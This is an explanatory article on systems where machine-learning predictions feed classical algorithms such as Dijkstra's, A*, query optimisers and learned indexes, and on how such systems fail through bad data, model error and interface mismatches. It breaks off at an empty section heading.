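# Machine learning in front of classical algorithms: how such systems are built and how they fail

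## What these systems are and what they are called

Many computer systems combine a learned component with a classical algorithm. A learned component is software whose behaviour engineers fitted to data, such as a neural network that recognises objects in photographs or a regression model that forecasts demand. A classical algorithm is a procedure that someone wrote by hand, with stated inputs and outputs, such as a route planner, a timetable solver, or the part of a database that decides how to run a query. In a hybrid system, the output of one becomes the input of the other. The learned component often comes first and turns messy observations into the numbers the algorithm needs.

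The appeal of a classical algorithm is its guarantee. For example, binary search finds an entry in a sorted list of a million names within 20 comparisons, and a short proof covers every such list, including those nobody has tested. The proof requires the list to be in order, a condition that computer scientists call a precondition. If the list is out of order, the proof does not apply, and the search may report a name as missing when it is there.

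To build a learned component, engineers instead choose a type of function with adjustable numbers (parameters) and collect past cases with known answers. Training changes the parameters step by step until the function's outputs are close to those answers. Prediction then applies the finished function to a new case. In *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues (2021) distinguish training, which goes from particular cases to a general model, from prediction, which goes from the general model back to a particular case. Nobody writes down the right output for every possible input, and often nobody could. For this reason, *From Models to Systems*, a textbook chapter on software products with machine-learning parts, advises engineers to treat every model as an "unreliable function" that will sometimes return unexpected results. Testing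 measures the error rate on a sample of cases but doesn't guarantee that the model will be right on the next one.

When a classical algorithm runs on a learned model's output, the algorithm's proof still holds, but it applies to the model's numbers rather than to the world. A planner proven to find the quickest route finds the one that is quickest according to the predicted times. Retraining the model can change the routes even if no one changes the planner's code. Understanding how the whole system will behave therefore requires examining the data as well as the code, and established ways of certifying software did not allow for that. DARPA, the US military's research agency, described them in a briefing as applicable only to "non-learning systems operating in well-characterized environments".

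Training data also become outdated. Conditions may change after a model is trained, which statisticians call distribution shift, and the error rate from the original tests is then a poor guide to the model's accuracy. Google's map service faced a large shift in early 2020, when the COVID-19 lockdowns started and worldwide traffic fell by up to 50%, as Lau (2020) reports in *Google Maps 101*. Google then changed its models to favour the last two to four weeks of traffic history over older records, which were accurate but described traffic before the lockdowns.

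### A delivery route

A courier firm, for example, might need to send a van from its depot to a customer. It has GPS traces from vehicles on the road, each a list of positions and times, and traffic reports of closures from the city authorities and accidents from drivers. A model uses this data to predict the travel time for each stretch of road. A shortest-path algorithm then uses those predictions to pick the route.

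Software first has to decide which road each GPS position belongs to, a step engineers call map matching. In *Pricing rides as option contracts* (2026), an outside service matched GPS traces from trips in Quebec City to 46,386 one-way road segments, half of them shorter than about 81 metres. With segments this short, an error of tens of metres can assign a van's speed to the wrong one. Some roads also carry few vehicles that report live data. Predictions for these roads, and for the distant parts of a long route, rely more heavily on historical data, according to Google's developer documentation.

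For the last step, the firm uses the method Edsger Dijkstra (1959) described in *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs*. It treats the map as a graph, in which junctions are nodes and the roads between them are edges, each with a length, here the travel time. For every junction, the algorithm keeps the shortest time from the depot found so far. Among the junctions not yet closed, it picks the one with the shortest time, closes it, and checks whether going through it gives a quicker route to any neighbour not yet closed. It repeats this until it closes the customer's junction.

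Suppose the road from the depot to junction A takes 7 minutes and the road to junction B takes 4. A one-way link from B to A takes 2 minutes. The customer is 3 minutes from A and 9 minutes from B. The algorithm closes B first, at 4 minutes, and finds that the van can reach A in 6 minutes instead of 7, and the customer in 13. It then closes A at 6 minutes, which cuts the travel time to the customer to 9, and closes the customer last. The route is depot, B, A, customer.

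Closing a junction for good saves a lot of work, but it is safe only if no road has a negative time. With non-negative times, any detour through a junction that is still open starts out at least as long as the time already found and cannot get shorter. A straight-line regression model, however, can predict negative values. Suppose it predicts 8 minutes for the road to B and −3 minutes for the link. The algorithm closes A at 7 minutes, before it has followed any road out of B. By the predicted times, the van could reach A through B in 5 minutes, but A is already closed, so the algorithm returns the route depot, A, customer at 10 minutes instead of the 8-minute route through B. It raises no error. A slower algorithm, Bellman–Ford, accepts negative edges and would find the 8-minute route, but this would not help the courier, because the error is in the model's prediction of a negative travel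 time, which no real road can have.

Dijkstra's 1959 note does not state that lengths must be non-negative, perhaps because he wrote of "lengths", which are never negative in the everyday sense. He did state that at least one path must exist between any two nodes. When a model supplies the lengths, somebody has to write down both conditions and check them.

Singer, Bistritz and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Cyclostationarity Predictive Routing Is Almost as Good as Real-Time Data-based Routing*, built something close to this example for Seoul, using average travel times from road sensors rather than GPS traces. Their raw data covered 5,048 road segments at intervals of about 10 minutes. They repaired gaps, matched the segments to a street map and kept only the largest part of the network in which every junction can be reached from every other, which satisfied Dijkstra's stated condition.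 This left 4,729 segments.

Their model is simple by current standards. It extracts 25 city-wide patterns of travel time from one month of data. For each time slot in the week, it averages how strongly each pattern appeared in earlier weeks, then adds the patterns, weighted by these averages, to predict the travel time on every road. To route a trip, the researchers ran Dijkstra's algorithm on the predicted times, moved along the first road of the result, and ran it again from the next junction. They tested this on 4.6 million combinations of start, destination and departure time, all for trips of at least half an hour, using 13 months of recorded traffic. Trips took 1.23 minutes longer on average than under the same procedure with real-time data, and about one in a hundred took more than 11.85 minutes longer. This extra travel time from deciding on predictions is the regret, though Singer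 and colleagues measure it against a real-time planner that is itself imperfect.

Some travel-time models run after the route planner instead of in front of it. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes one that estimates the arrival time for a route another system has already proposed. It takes live and historical speeds as inputs and trains on journeys that vehicles made, much as the courier's model would. Google also uses traffic forecasts to choose routes, as Lau explains. The model predicts one time for a whole chain of about 20 segments, because errors can accumulate when separate predictions are added up. Dijkstra's algorithm adds up the times of separate edges, so the courier could not use those chain times without redrawing the map as a graph of chains.

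### The names in use

Literature on the courier's problem appears under several headings. *From Models to Systems* notes that there is "no standard term" even within software engineering, and lists several that are in use.

Software engineers use the term *machine-learning-enabled systems*, and use "ML-infused" and "ML-based" to mean much the same thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021) examines what goes wrong between the teams who build them. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) covers the communication and process problems of such projects. The term may well be older than both papers. It applies to any product that contains a trained model, and the textbook's examples include an audio transcription service and a tax program that predicts the risk of an audit.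 The courier's system qualifies, but the name doesn't indicate that a proven algorithm depends on the model.

In safety-critical control the usual term is *learning-enabled component*. The adjective was in official use by August 2017, when DARPA (2017) announced its Assured Autonomy programme, which aimed to guarantee the safety of "learning-enabled autonomous systems" such as driverless vehicles and drones. The term names one part of a machine, which suits engineers who have to argue for the machine's safety claim by claim. If the van drove itself, the travel-time model would count as such a component. The term fits less well when the planner prints directions for a human driver.

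Researchers in artificial intelligence call these systems *hybrid* or *neuro-symbolic AI*. "Symbolic" refers to knowledge written down explicitly, such as rules, logical statements or a graph of named things. The name goes back at least to the 2000s. In *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019) mention a workshop series on neural-symbolic learning that was by then more than a decade old. They attribute the interest in combining the two approaches to their complementary weaknesses. Learning systems need very large training sets and rarely offer reasons that a person can follow, while symbolic systems cope badly with noise and depend on knowledge that is expensive for experts to enter. One of their examples is AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Like the courier's planner, it combines a learned part with a classical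 search procedure. The learned part estimates the value of board positions, and the search uses those values to choose a move, although popular accounts treat AlphaGo as a single learned system.

The scope of "hybrid" is less clear. Van Bekkum and colleagues complain that the literature uses the word "rather nebulously". Their catalogue of design patterns breaks systems down into elementary steps of training, inference and transformation, and they call any combination of steps hybrid if it is neither plain machine learning nor plain reasoning over a knowledge base. The courier's system qualifies if a road map counts as a symbolic model. That seems fair, since the map's nodes and edges stand for real junctions and roads, but a logician might object that adding up minutes is hardly reasoning. The names also overlap. A later DARPA call for proposals asked for algorithms that integrate symbolic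 reasoning with machine learning to produce "assured" systems, so it used the AI researchers' label for the safety engineers' aim.

Theorists use the narrower terms *learning-augmented algorithm* and *algorithm with predictions* for an algorithm that takes two inputs: a problem and a prediction about it, such as a guess at the answer. Michael Mitzenmacher and Sergei Vassilvitskii titled a 2020 book chapter "Algorithms with Predictions". To find a name in a sorted list, such an algorithm can start at the predicted position and search outwards if the name is not there. A poor guess slows the search but never produces a wrong answer, and theorists prove limits on how much time it can add. The courier has no such protection, because the predicted times are themselves the problem that Dijkstra's algorithm solves, and it has no true times to check them against. Either term would fit a planner that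 worked on known times and used the model only for a hint about where to search first.

The term *predict-then-optimise* comes from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics concerned with planning and logistics. A model estimates the unknown numbers in a decision problem, and a solver finds the best decision as though the estimates were true. The courier's system works exactly this way. The term also suggests judging a system by how good its decisions turn out to be. Singer and colleagues adopt this standard when they write that their objective is predictions faithful enough to support reliable routes, rather than minimal prediction error as such.

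Engineers who build on large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, use the term *compound AI system* for a product that combines several models, prompts, databases and ordinary code. *From Models to Systems* describes one such pattern, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The term would fit the courier's system best if a language model read the written traffic reports and passed the closures on to the planner.

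| Name | Community | What it picks out | Does the courier's system fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning-enabled system | Software engineering | Any product with a trained model inside | Yes, but so does a transcription service |
| Learning-enabled component | Safety-critical control | The learned part of a vehicle or other machine | The travel-time model does, if the van drives itself |
| Hybrid or neuro-symbolic AI | Artificial intelligence | Learning combined with explicit knowledge or reasoning | Yes, if a road map counts as symbolic |
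| Learning-augmented algorithm | Theory of algorithms | An algorithm that takes a prediction in addition to its problem | Not as described: the predictions are the problem |
| Predict-then-optimise | Operations research | A solver that runs on estimated numbers | Yes, exactly |
| Compound AI system | Language-model engineering | Several models and tools in one product | Loosely; clearly so if a language model reads the traffic reports |

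### Three sources of failure

Suppose the van arrives 25 minutes late. The planner's code may have a bug, a kind of fault that ordinary software testing is meant to catch. The causes specific to hybrid systems are in the data, the learned component, or the interface, where the model's output becomes the algorithm's input.

Traffic data can be wrong or incomplete for ordinary reasons. Map matching can assign a van's slow speed on a service road to the motorway beside it. A driver may never report an accident, or a sensor may stop working. In the Seoul study, about 5.5% of the values were still missing after Singer and colleagues had filled the short gaps and discarded the long blackouts, so they estimated these from neighbouring roads. A model can process such records correctly and still produce a bad forecast.

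The learned component can also be wrong when its data are sound. *Learning Minimally-Congested Drive Times from Sparse Open Networks* (2026) reports average percentage errors of 3% to 17% for the best travel-time models, and above 20% for simple methods that ignore traffic signals, turns and junction delays. With a 15% error, a trip predicted to take 40 minutes typically takes 34 or 46. Distribution shift is another example, because the old records were accurate and the model fitted them correctly. The usual remedy is to retrain the model. The Seoul model remained accurate over 13 months of tests with its 25 patterns fixed, while the weekly averages kept updating. Singer and colleagues still caution that urban development may change the patterns.

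Interface failures are harder to see, because each part works as specified. Suppose the model is documented to output 0 for any road on which it has too little data, and the planner is documented to accept any non-negative number. Both parts pass their tests, but together they send vans down the roads with too little data, because the planner treats the 0 as a travel time.

Timing causes a subtler problem, because a travel time holds for a particular moment, while a plain run of Dijkstra's algorithm treats it as valid for the whole trip. In about a quarter of the Seoul trips, routes from the weekly forecast were faster than routes from real-time data. Singer and colleagues explain that repeated re-routing on live data can commit a driver to a detour around a jam that soon clears. The live data described current traffic, and the shortest-path calculation was correct, but the planner had no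 information to show that a travel time for eight o'clock would be out of date by twenty past.

Lewis and colleagues define an *ML mismatch* as a problem that arises because data scientists, software engineers or operations staff made a false assumption about part of the system, and that sharing information would have prevented. They found 140 cases in interviews with 20 practitioners. The largest group, 36%, concerned the trained model when one team handed it to another. The most common complaints in this group were missing test cases and missing specifications, at 17% each, and a further 14% concerned information needed to interpret the model's output. One software engineer said they never managed to get a description of the existing components and their specifications from the data scientists.

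These figures come from interviews with the researchers' own professional contacts, and their definition covers more than the interface between a model and an algorithm. It also includes, for instance, models that needed more computing power than the production machines had. The researchers excluded any fault internal to one team and any that better communication could not have fixed, such as a shortage of training data. The study is thus good evidence that practitioners regularly run into interface failures, but it does not show whether these are more common than bad data or weak models.

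## Choosing what the learned part decides

The effect of a wrong prediction depends heavily on what the designer lets the learned component decide. A wrong travel time can change a courier's route, while a wrong guess at a name's position in a sorted list only lengthens the search.

Van Harmelen and ten Teije devised a notation for comparing such designs, which they call a boxology. Ovals stand for components that compute: "ML" for a learned component and "KR", short for knowledge representation, for one that reasons from explicit knowledge. A classical algorithm can take the place of KR. Boxes stand for what passes between the ovals: "data" for images, text or measurements, and "sym" for symbols, which refer to things in the world. On one line, their pattern for the Go program AlphaGo is:

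data → ML → sym → KR → sym

The courier's system fits the same line, with GPS traces on the left, a road map with predicted times in the middle and a route on the right. Van Harmelen and ten Teije tested their patterns against more than 50 papers, but concede that they found no crisp distinction between data and symbols. Van Bekkum and colleagues later added a hexagon for models, such as a trained network or a set of rules, to distinguish them from the individual cases they are applied to.

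Some of the patterns have an extra arrow that brings background knowledge into KR. This arrow matters more than the order of the ovals for judging guarantees, because the background knowledge gives the classical algorithm facts that did not come from the learned component.

### Supplying the algorithm's input

In many driverless cars, learned components supply almost all of the motion planner's information about the surrounding traffic. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, worked this way when its engineers described its planner in 2018. Neural networks turned laser scans and camera images into a list of obstacles, each with a position, size, speed and type. Another component predicted where each one would move over the next few seconds.

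The planner then measures how far each obstacle lies along a lane's centre line and how far to the side of it. It picks a rough path past the obstacles from a grid of candidates using dynamic programming, which builds the best path from the best partial paths, and then smooths the result by optimisation. It repeats both steps for speed, first choosing whether to pass ahead of or behind each moving obstacle and then smoothing the acceleration. A fraction of a second later, it starts again with a new list of obstacles.

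This is the plain chain, with the obstacle list as the middle box. The planner can guarantee that its path avoids every obstacle on the list. If the list omits a pedestrian, the planner may return a path straight through her without violating that guarantee. If the list contains an obstacle that does not exist, the car brakes unnecessarily. Frequent replanning corrects some of these errors, but a detector that misses someone in one image may well miss her in the next because the two images are almost identical.

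### Supplying estimates that steer a search

A database query specifies which rows a user wants but not how to find them. The query optimiser compares possible plans, estimates how long each will take from the number of rows it expects each step to produce, and runs the fastest. A learned model can predict these row counts. Suppose the courier firm asks for last week's late parcels and the names of their drivers. The model predicts 200 late parcels, so the optimiser chooses to look up each parcel's driver separately. If a snowstorm actually delayed 200,000 parcels, the database makes 200,000 look-ups when a single pass through the table of drivers would have been faster.

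Both plans return the same rows because the optimiser chooses only among equivalent plans. A wrong estimate makes the query slower, sometimes much slower, but does not change the answer. In box notation, the arrow between KR and ML runs both ways because KR calls ML for an estimate whenever it considers a plan. A separate arrow runs from the stored tables to KR.

The lost time can still be hard to explain. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of algorithms that use fallible predictions, describes a hypothetical database whose row estimate becomes invalid when engineers reorganise its tables. The optimiser then joins the tables in a poor order, and a downstream scheduler has no information about what caused the delay.

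A* search also uses estimates as it runs, but in A* a wrong estimate can change the answer. Like Dijkstra's algorithm, A* keeps the cost g(n) of the lowest-cost known path from the start to each node n. It next selects the node with the lowest f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where the heuristic h(n) estimates the remaining cost to the goal. A good heuristic directs the search toward the goal. If h(n) never exceeds the true remaining cost h\*(n), the heuristic is *admissible*, and the path A* has found when it first selects the goal is the lowest-cost path, as *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) explains.

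Work on the Rubik's Cube shows how a learned heuristic can come close to never overestimating the distance to a solution. The cube has 4.33 × 10¹⁹ positions, far too many for a table of distances. The eight corner pieces alone have only 8! × 3⁷ arrangements, about 88 million, so a computer can store the exact number of moves needed to solve each one. Solving the whole cube also solves the corners, so the stored number never exceeds the true distance. In "Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*", Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) trained neural networks to reproduce several such tables, using a training objective that discourages overestimates. To solve a scrambled cube with such a heuristic, A* generates the positions one move away, reduces each to its corner pattern, estimates its distance, and continues from the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining.

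The networks gave stronger estimates than conventionally compressed tables of the same size. They overestimated in about one case in a million, and never on the eight-corner table. Here an engineer can check the network against every case because a finite table lists them all, but most learned heuristics have no such table. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (2025) notes that neural heuristics are not necessarily admissible and that computing them can become the slowest part of the search.

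#### How much an overestimate can cost

Suppose the heuristic may overestimate, but by no more than a factor w, so that h(n) ≤ w·h\*(n) at every node, with w at least 1. Let C\* be the cost of the best path. At every moment before the search ends, some node n on that path is waiting for selection with its true shortest cost from the start. For this node,

f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + w·h\*(n) ≤ w·(g(n) + h\*(n)) = w·C\*.

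The search ends when A* selects the goal. The heuristic is zero there, so the goal's f is the cost C of the path found. A* selected the goal ahead of n, so C is at most f(n), which is at most w·C\*.

Futuhi and Sturtevant prove the finer bound that the extra cost, C − C\*, is at most the largest value of h(v) − h\*(v) over the nodes v on the best path. With a factor-w heuristic, this difference is at most (w − 1)·C\*, so the finer bound also gives C ≤ w·C\*.

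The courier's map can serve as a check, this time with known, correct travel times. The van can reach A directly in 7 minutes, or in 6 through B, which is 4 minutes from the depot. The best route, through B and A, takes 9 minutes, and the true remaining time is 5 minutes at B and 3 at A. If the model has A right but predicts 7.5 minutes at B, 1.5 times the true value, then f is 10 at A and 11.5 at B. The search goes to A, reaches the customer at 10 minutes and stops. This route is 1 minute longer than the best one, within the 2.5 extra minutes allowed by Futuhi and Sturtevant's bound, and its total of 10 minutes is within the 13.5 allowed by the factor of 1.5.

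The guarantee has several conditions:

- The edge costs must be non-negative and correct. If a model predicts these too, the factor applies to predicted minutes and limits nothing on the road.
- The heuristic must be zero at the goal, and the search must continue until it selects the goal, not merely until it first finds a way there.
- The factor must hold at every node on the best path. An average error from a test set does not establish this.
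- A* must be free to reopen a node, which means returning to one it has already closed when it finds a cheaper way there.

Programmers sometimes leave out reopening to save time. Suppose the model predicts the correct 5 minutes at B but 0 at A. Neither is an overestimate, so w is 1 and the search should return the best route. A has an f of 7 and B an f of 9, so the search closes A first, at 7 minutes. It then goes to B and finds that the van can reach A in 6 minutes, but it has to reopen A to use this shorter time. Without reopening, it returns the 10-minute route.

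The problem arises because the estimate drops from 5 to 0 across a 2-minute link. A *consistent* heuristic never drops by more than the edge's weight, so A* never needs to reopen a node. For any other heuristic, Futuhi and Sturtevant cite a weaker bound that holds without reopening. The path A* finds is longer than the best path by at most the sum of the excess drops along the best path, which is 3 minutes here. A* also still finds a path if one exists, according to *A Differentiable Loss Function for Learning Heuristics in A* (2022).

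Lowering every prediction by the same safety margin does not help with such drops, because it leaves the differences between neighbouring nodes unchanged. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) notes this about the margin it uses to prevent overestimates. In the puzzles it tested, the search never had to reopen a node, which is encouraging but may not hold for other problems.

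An engineer can also impose the factor w. For the courier, the straight-line distance to the customer divided by the highest speed limit is a lower bound on the remaining time. If the program caps the model's estimate at w times this bound and replaces negative values with zero, the heuristic cannot overestimate by a factor of more than w, however badly the model performs. But the cap will sometimes lower good estimates in slow city traffic, where the bound is far below the true time.

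Some search algorithms deliberately overestimate the remaining path cost. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* describes a version of A* that multiplies g, the path cost so far, by a number λ between 0 and 1, which gives the heuristic h more weight. Halving g ranks the nodes exactly as doubling h would, so if h is admissible, the cost of the path found is at most twice the optimum. At λ = 0, the search follows h alone and the path cost has no such limit.

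### Choosing the algorithm or writing its rules

Some problems have several correct algorithms, and the fastest one varies widely from case to case. SATzilla, a program from the 2000s, chooses among solvers that decide whether a logical formula can be true. It first measures features of the formula, such as the number of variables and clauses. Regression models then predict how long each solver would take, and SATzilla runs the one with the shortest predicted time. Any solver that finishes gives a correct answer, so a poor choice delays the answer or, under a strict deadline, may prevent one.

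This protection disappears when the learned component writes the rules that the classical part carries out. Cloudflare, a company that filters internet traffic on its way to customers' websites, announced such a product in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* (2026). It aims to stop bots, programs that imitate human visitors to copy content or try out stolen passwords. According to Cloudflare, a model retrains continuously on live traffic, and when it detects a new kind of bot, the system generates a narrow rule to block it. Before new detections take effect, they run in the background on live traffic to test for false alarms. The rules are meant to be short-lived, so that attackers have little time to work out how to avoid them, but they had not yet been released when the blog post appeared on 31 August 2026.

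In van Bekkum and colleagues' version of the notation, the learned component's output here is a hexagon, the symbol for a model, which KR will apply to many cases. The rule engine is guaranteed only to apply each rule exactly as written. If a rule describes a popular browser instead of a bot, the engine will block every visitor who uses that browser until the rule expires or somebody deletes it. A wrong rule can repeat the same mistake across thousands of sites, whereas a wrong travel time affects only the routes that use one road.

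Written rules have an advantage over a model that judges each request directly, because an engineer can read a rule, run it on recorded traffic and remove it without retraining anything. Outsiders do not know how well Cloudflare's background test works, since the press release gives no false-alarm rate.

### Proposing an answer for a classical check

A learned component can do the least harm when it produces an answer that a classical procedure can verify or correct. The best-known example is the learned index from *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017). A database index finds a record's position from its key, such as a timestamp. The usual index is a B-tree, which narrows the range at each level until one small block of records is left. Kraska and colleagues observed that a B-tree is already like a model because it predicts a position with a known maximum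 error, and that other models could do the same.

Their index works on records sorted by key. One model roughly predicts a key's position, and this prediction selects one of thousands of small models, often straight-line formulas, each responsible for one part of the data. The small model predicts the position more precisely. When the index is built, the program runs the models on every stored key and records each small model's worst overestimate and worst underestimate. A look-up then performs a binary search within the range that these two errors set around the predicted position.

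A full binary search of 100 million records takes up to 27 comparisons. If the selected model's predicted position was never off by more than 100 places, searching within that range takes at most 8. The search compares the real keys, so the prediction cannot make it return the wrong record. In box notation, the extra arrow into KR represents the sorted records.

The stored error is a true maximum rather than a statistical estimate, because the program has tried every key in the database. Few applications of machine learning allow this. The guarantee covers only those keys. A search for an absent key, for instance to find the first record after midnight, can end in the wrong place if the model's predictions do not always rise with the key. Kraska and colleagues suggest widening the search whenever it ends at the edge of its range. *ALEX* (2019) presents an index that supports insertions, updates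 and deletions, and notes that the original index does not. Zhao and colleagues point out that, in general, a stored bound depends on how well the model fits particular data. Protecting against every possible error requires a search that can extend to the whole list, which can take as long as an ordinary binary search.

Kraska and colleagues' first learned index, a neural network in a standard machine-learning framework, took about 80,000 nanoseconds per prediction, while a complete B-tree look-up took about 300. Most of that time was overhead from the framework, which was designed for much larger models. With specially generated code, the two-level index took 126 to 222 nanoseconds per look-up in 200 million web-server records, compared with 260 for the fastest B-tree, and was between about a quarter and a hundredth of the B-tree's size. On text keys the gain was small, and several versions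 were slower than the B-tree. The researchers ran these tests themselves, and only on data that did not change.

They also limit the worst case by having the program replace any small model whose largest error exceeds a threshold with a B-tree. On very irregular data, the whole index becomes a B-tree. With the PGM-index, which Zhao and colleagues describe, the engineer chooses a maximum error ε, and the program covers the n keys with the fewest straight-line segments that stay within it, never more than n/(2ε). For 100 million keys and a maximum error of 100 places, the index needs at most 500,000 segments. Irregular data take more memory, but the error stays within the limit.

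Proposals can also speed up harder problems. Suppose the courier has two vans and two parcels. Van 1 would take 4 minutes to deliver parcel P and 6 to deliver Q, and van 2 would take 5 and 9. The learned component proposes a number for each van and parcel: 0 for van 1, 2 for van 2, 3 for P and 6 for Q. The sum of a van's number and a parcel's number never exceeds the delivery time for that pair. Every complete assignment uses each van and each parcel once, so its delivery times add up to at least 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 minutes. Giving Q to van 1 and P to van 2 takes exactly 11 minutes, so it is optimal. Checking this takes four comparisons and an addition, and the proof holds wherever the numbers came from.

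Zhao and colleagues report work by Dinitz and others in which a matching algorithm starts from a predicted dual solution, a set of numbers that must satisfy certain inequalities. If the prediction breaks one of the inequalities, the algorithm has to repair it before going on. The result is still exact, and the running time grows with the distance between the predicted numbers and good ones.

The learned Bloom filter, also described by Zhao and colleagues, answers whether a key belongs to a stored set. A classifier answers first, and a conventional filter holds the members that the classifier would wrongly reject. This backup ensures that the system never misses a member, but the system still sometimes reports a non-member as present. How often that happens depends on the classifier and on which keys people look up.

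The delivery example has the same limitation. The proof of optimality holds only for the travel times given to the solver, so if those are predictions, the assignment may not be the best one for the actual times. A learned index can check its prediction against the record it finds, but a travel-time prediction can't be checked until the van has made the trip. The travel-time model's largest past error doesn't limit its future errors, as it would for an index, because tomorrow's traffic was not among the cases tested. The same limitation applies when a language model proposes the answer.

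### Whether to keep the classical part

A designer can also remove the classical algorithm and train one network to go from raw data to the final decision. In automated driving, such an *end-to-end* system turns camera images into steering and braking, or into a path for the car to follow. A *modular* system instead passes an explicit list of obstacles to a separate planner, as Apollo did.

The main argument for end-to-end learning is that any interface designed by hand discards information. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, made this case in October 2025 with two scenes of birds on a road, one in which they want to cross and one in which they intend to stay. A driver can see the difference, but it is hard to define a field for it in an obstacle list. A single network can pass on whatever information helps, and training can adjust its early stages to improve the driving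 instead of the accuracy of a list. The courier's interface has the same defect on a small scale, since one travel time per road cannot show that a jam will clear in twenty minutes.

Defenders of modular designs reply that an interface gives engineers something to inspect. After a near miss, engineers can find out whether the pedestrian was missing from the list of detected objects or the planner chose a path too close to her. They can also test the planner on millions of invented lists and forbid certain paths. A single network has no obvious place for such a rule, because nobody has to define what the numbers between its layers mean.

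The published evidence is too weak to justify the confidence on either side. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained perception, prediction and planning together, with learned vectors passing between them, and reported better planned paths than earlier systems. Their test compared each path with the one a human driver had taken in a recording. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li and colleagues (2024) then showed that a simple network could score about as well on the same benchmark from little more than the car's own motion, so a good score on it is poor evidence of scene understanding.

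*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) provides evidence for the modular side. It tested planners in a simulator where their decisions affected what happened next. A rule-based planner that followed the lane and tried out a few speeds and sideways offsets did better than the learned planners. But the simulator gave every planner a list of the surrounding objects, so the experiment could not measure what is lost when a car has to produce that list itself. Van Harmelen and ten Teije cite a study outside driving in which a learned symbolic map between perception and action made behaviour more robust and easier to transfer to new situations. Crash records from the companies' fleets do not answer the question either, because the fleets differ in sensors, roads and human supervision as well as software.

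Developers have begun to combine the two approaches. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a system whose parts exchange learned vectors, so that training can adjust all of them together. The system also produces explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer validates the planned path. In January 2026 the chip maker Nvidia presented driving software for a Mercedes-Benz car in which an end-to-end network does the main driving and a classical system runs beside it as a safeguard. Both designs are meant to reduce the loss of information between parts while keeping a way to check what the system does.

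The check's usefulness depends on where its data comes from. If the validating layer relies on the same cameras and the same detector as the network, both can miss the same pedestrian. A radar that measures the distance to whatever is ahead gives the layer an independent input. A runtime monitor, which can reject an output while the car is moving, needs such an input as much as the planner does.

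The table sets the end-to-end design beside the other positions.

| Position of the learned component | What is passed | What a wrong output costs | Can the answer be checked cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the input (obstacles, travel times) | A description of the world | A bad or dangerous decision, with no error message | Not by the algorithm alone; it needs another sensor or the later outcome |
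| Supplies row counts to a query optimiser | Estimated sizes | Time | The rows are correct under any plan; whether the plan was fastest is hard to tell |
| Supplies the heuristic in A* | Estimated remaining costs | Time and a costlier path, within factor w if the conditions hold | The path's cost, yes; that it is the best, only by more searching |
| Chooses among correct solvers | The name of a solver | Time, or a missed deadline | No check on the choice is needed for a correct answer |
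| Writes rules | Rules for many future cases | The same mistake repeated until the rule is removed | Partly, by running the rule on recorded cases |
| Proposes a position or a dual solution | A candidate answer | Time | Yes, against the stored records or the stated costs |
| Replaces the algorithm (end-to-end) | A path or control commands | Anything the machine is able to do | Only with a separate source of facts about the scene |

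## Taking in data nobody has cleaned

Hybrid systems usually run on data that somebody else collected, often for another purpose. Conventional software reads such data with a strict parser, which rejects any record that does not fit the expected format. If a traffic feed sends the word "fast" where a numeric speed should be, the parser raises an error and somebody looks into it.

A learned component rarely raises an error, because its formula returns a number for almost any numeric input. Suppose the courier's travel-time model adds 0.02 minutes to a road for each millimetre of snow, and a broken snow sensor reports 999. The model adds about 20 minutes. The travel time is still positive, so Dijkstra's algorithm accepts it, and the planner sends the van another way. The fault is even harder to notice with some models, such as regression trees. A regression tree sorts each case into a group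 of similar past cases and returns the group's average answer. Its output stays within the range of past travel times however absurd the input, so a range check on the output would never catch the fault.

Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues, in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, warn that subtle changes in the input can make a model's behaviour unpredictable. The model turns the 999 into an ordinary-looking number of minutes before the planner runs, so the check has to come before the model.

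### How defects show

A parser finds an empty cell immediately, but most other defects look like valid data. An engineer can find those only by comparing records with each other, with earlier data or with another source.

| Defect | Example in the courier's data | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | A road sensor sends no speed | The parser |
| Placeholder | 999 for snow depth, 0 for speed | A range check for the 999; for the 0, a count of how often it occurs |
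| Duplicate | A van's tracker sends the same hour twice | A comparison of vehicle numbers and times |
| Changed unit | Speeds arrive in mph instead of km/h | A comparison with earlier data or another source |
| Stale feed | Last night's speeds keep arriving | Old timestamps, or values that stop varying |
| Wrong label | A recorded trip time includes the driver's lunch | A person who looks at the case again, or similar trips that took far less time |
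| Planted record | A resident reports accidents that never happened | Often nothing in the record itself |

Placeholders are hardest to detect when they fall inside the normal range. A sensor that writes 0 km/h when it has no reading looks the same as a sensor on a blocked road. The share of zeros may expose the problem. If 2% of readings are zero on a normal day and 30% are zero today, either traffic has stopped across much of the city or a supplier's system has failed.

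Why data is missing matters too. If sensors fail mostly in heavy snow, when traffic is slowest, filling the gaps with the average speed makes snowy roads look faster than they are. *CURED* (2026), a demonstration tool for errors in tables, includes an algorithm for detecting the mechanism behind such errors.

Duplicates give some cases too much weight. If one copy of a trip is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model is tested on a trip it was trained on, and the measured error rate comes out too low. Duplicates can also stop a system from working, as when duplicate rows contributed to a Cloudflare outage in November 2025.

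### Training data and live data

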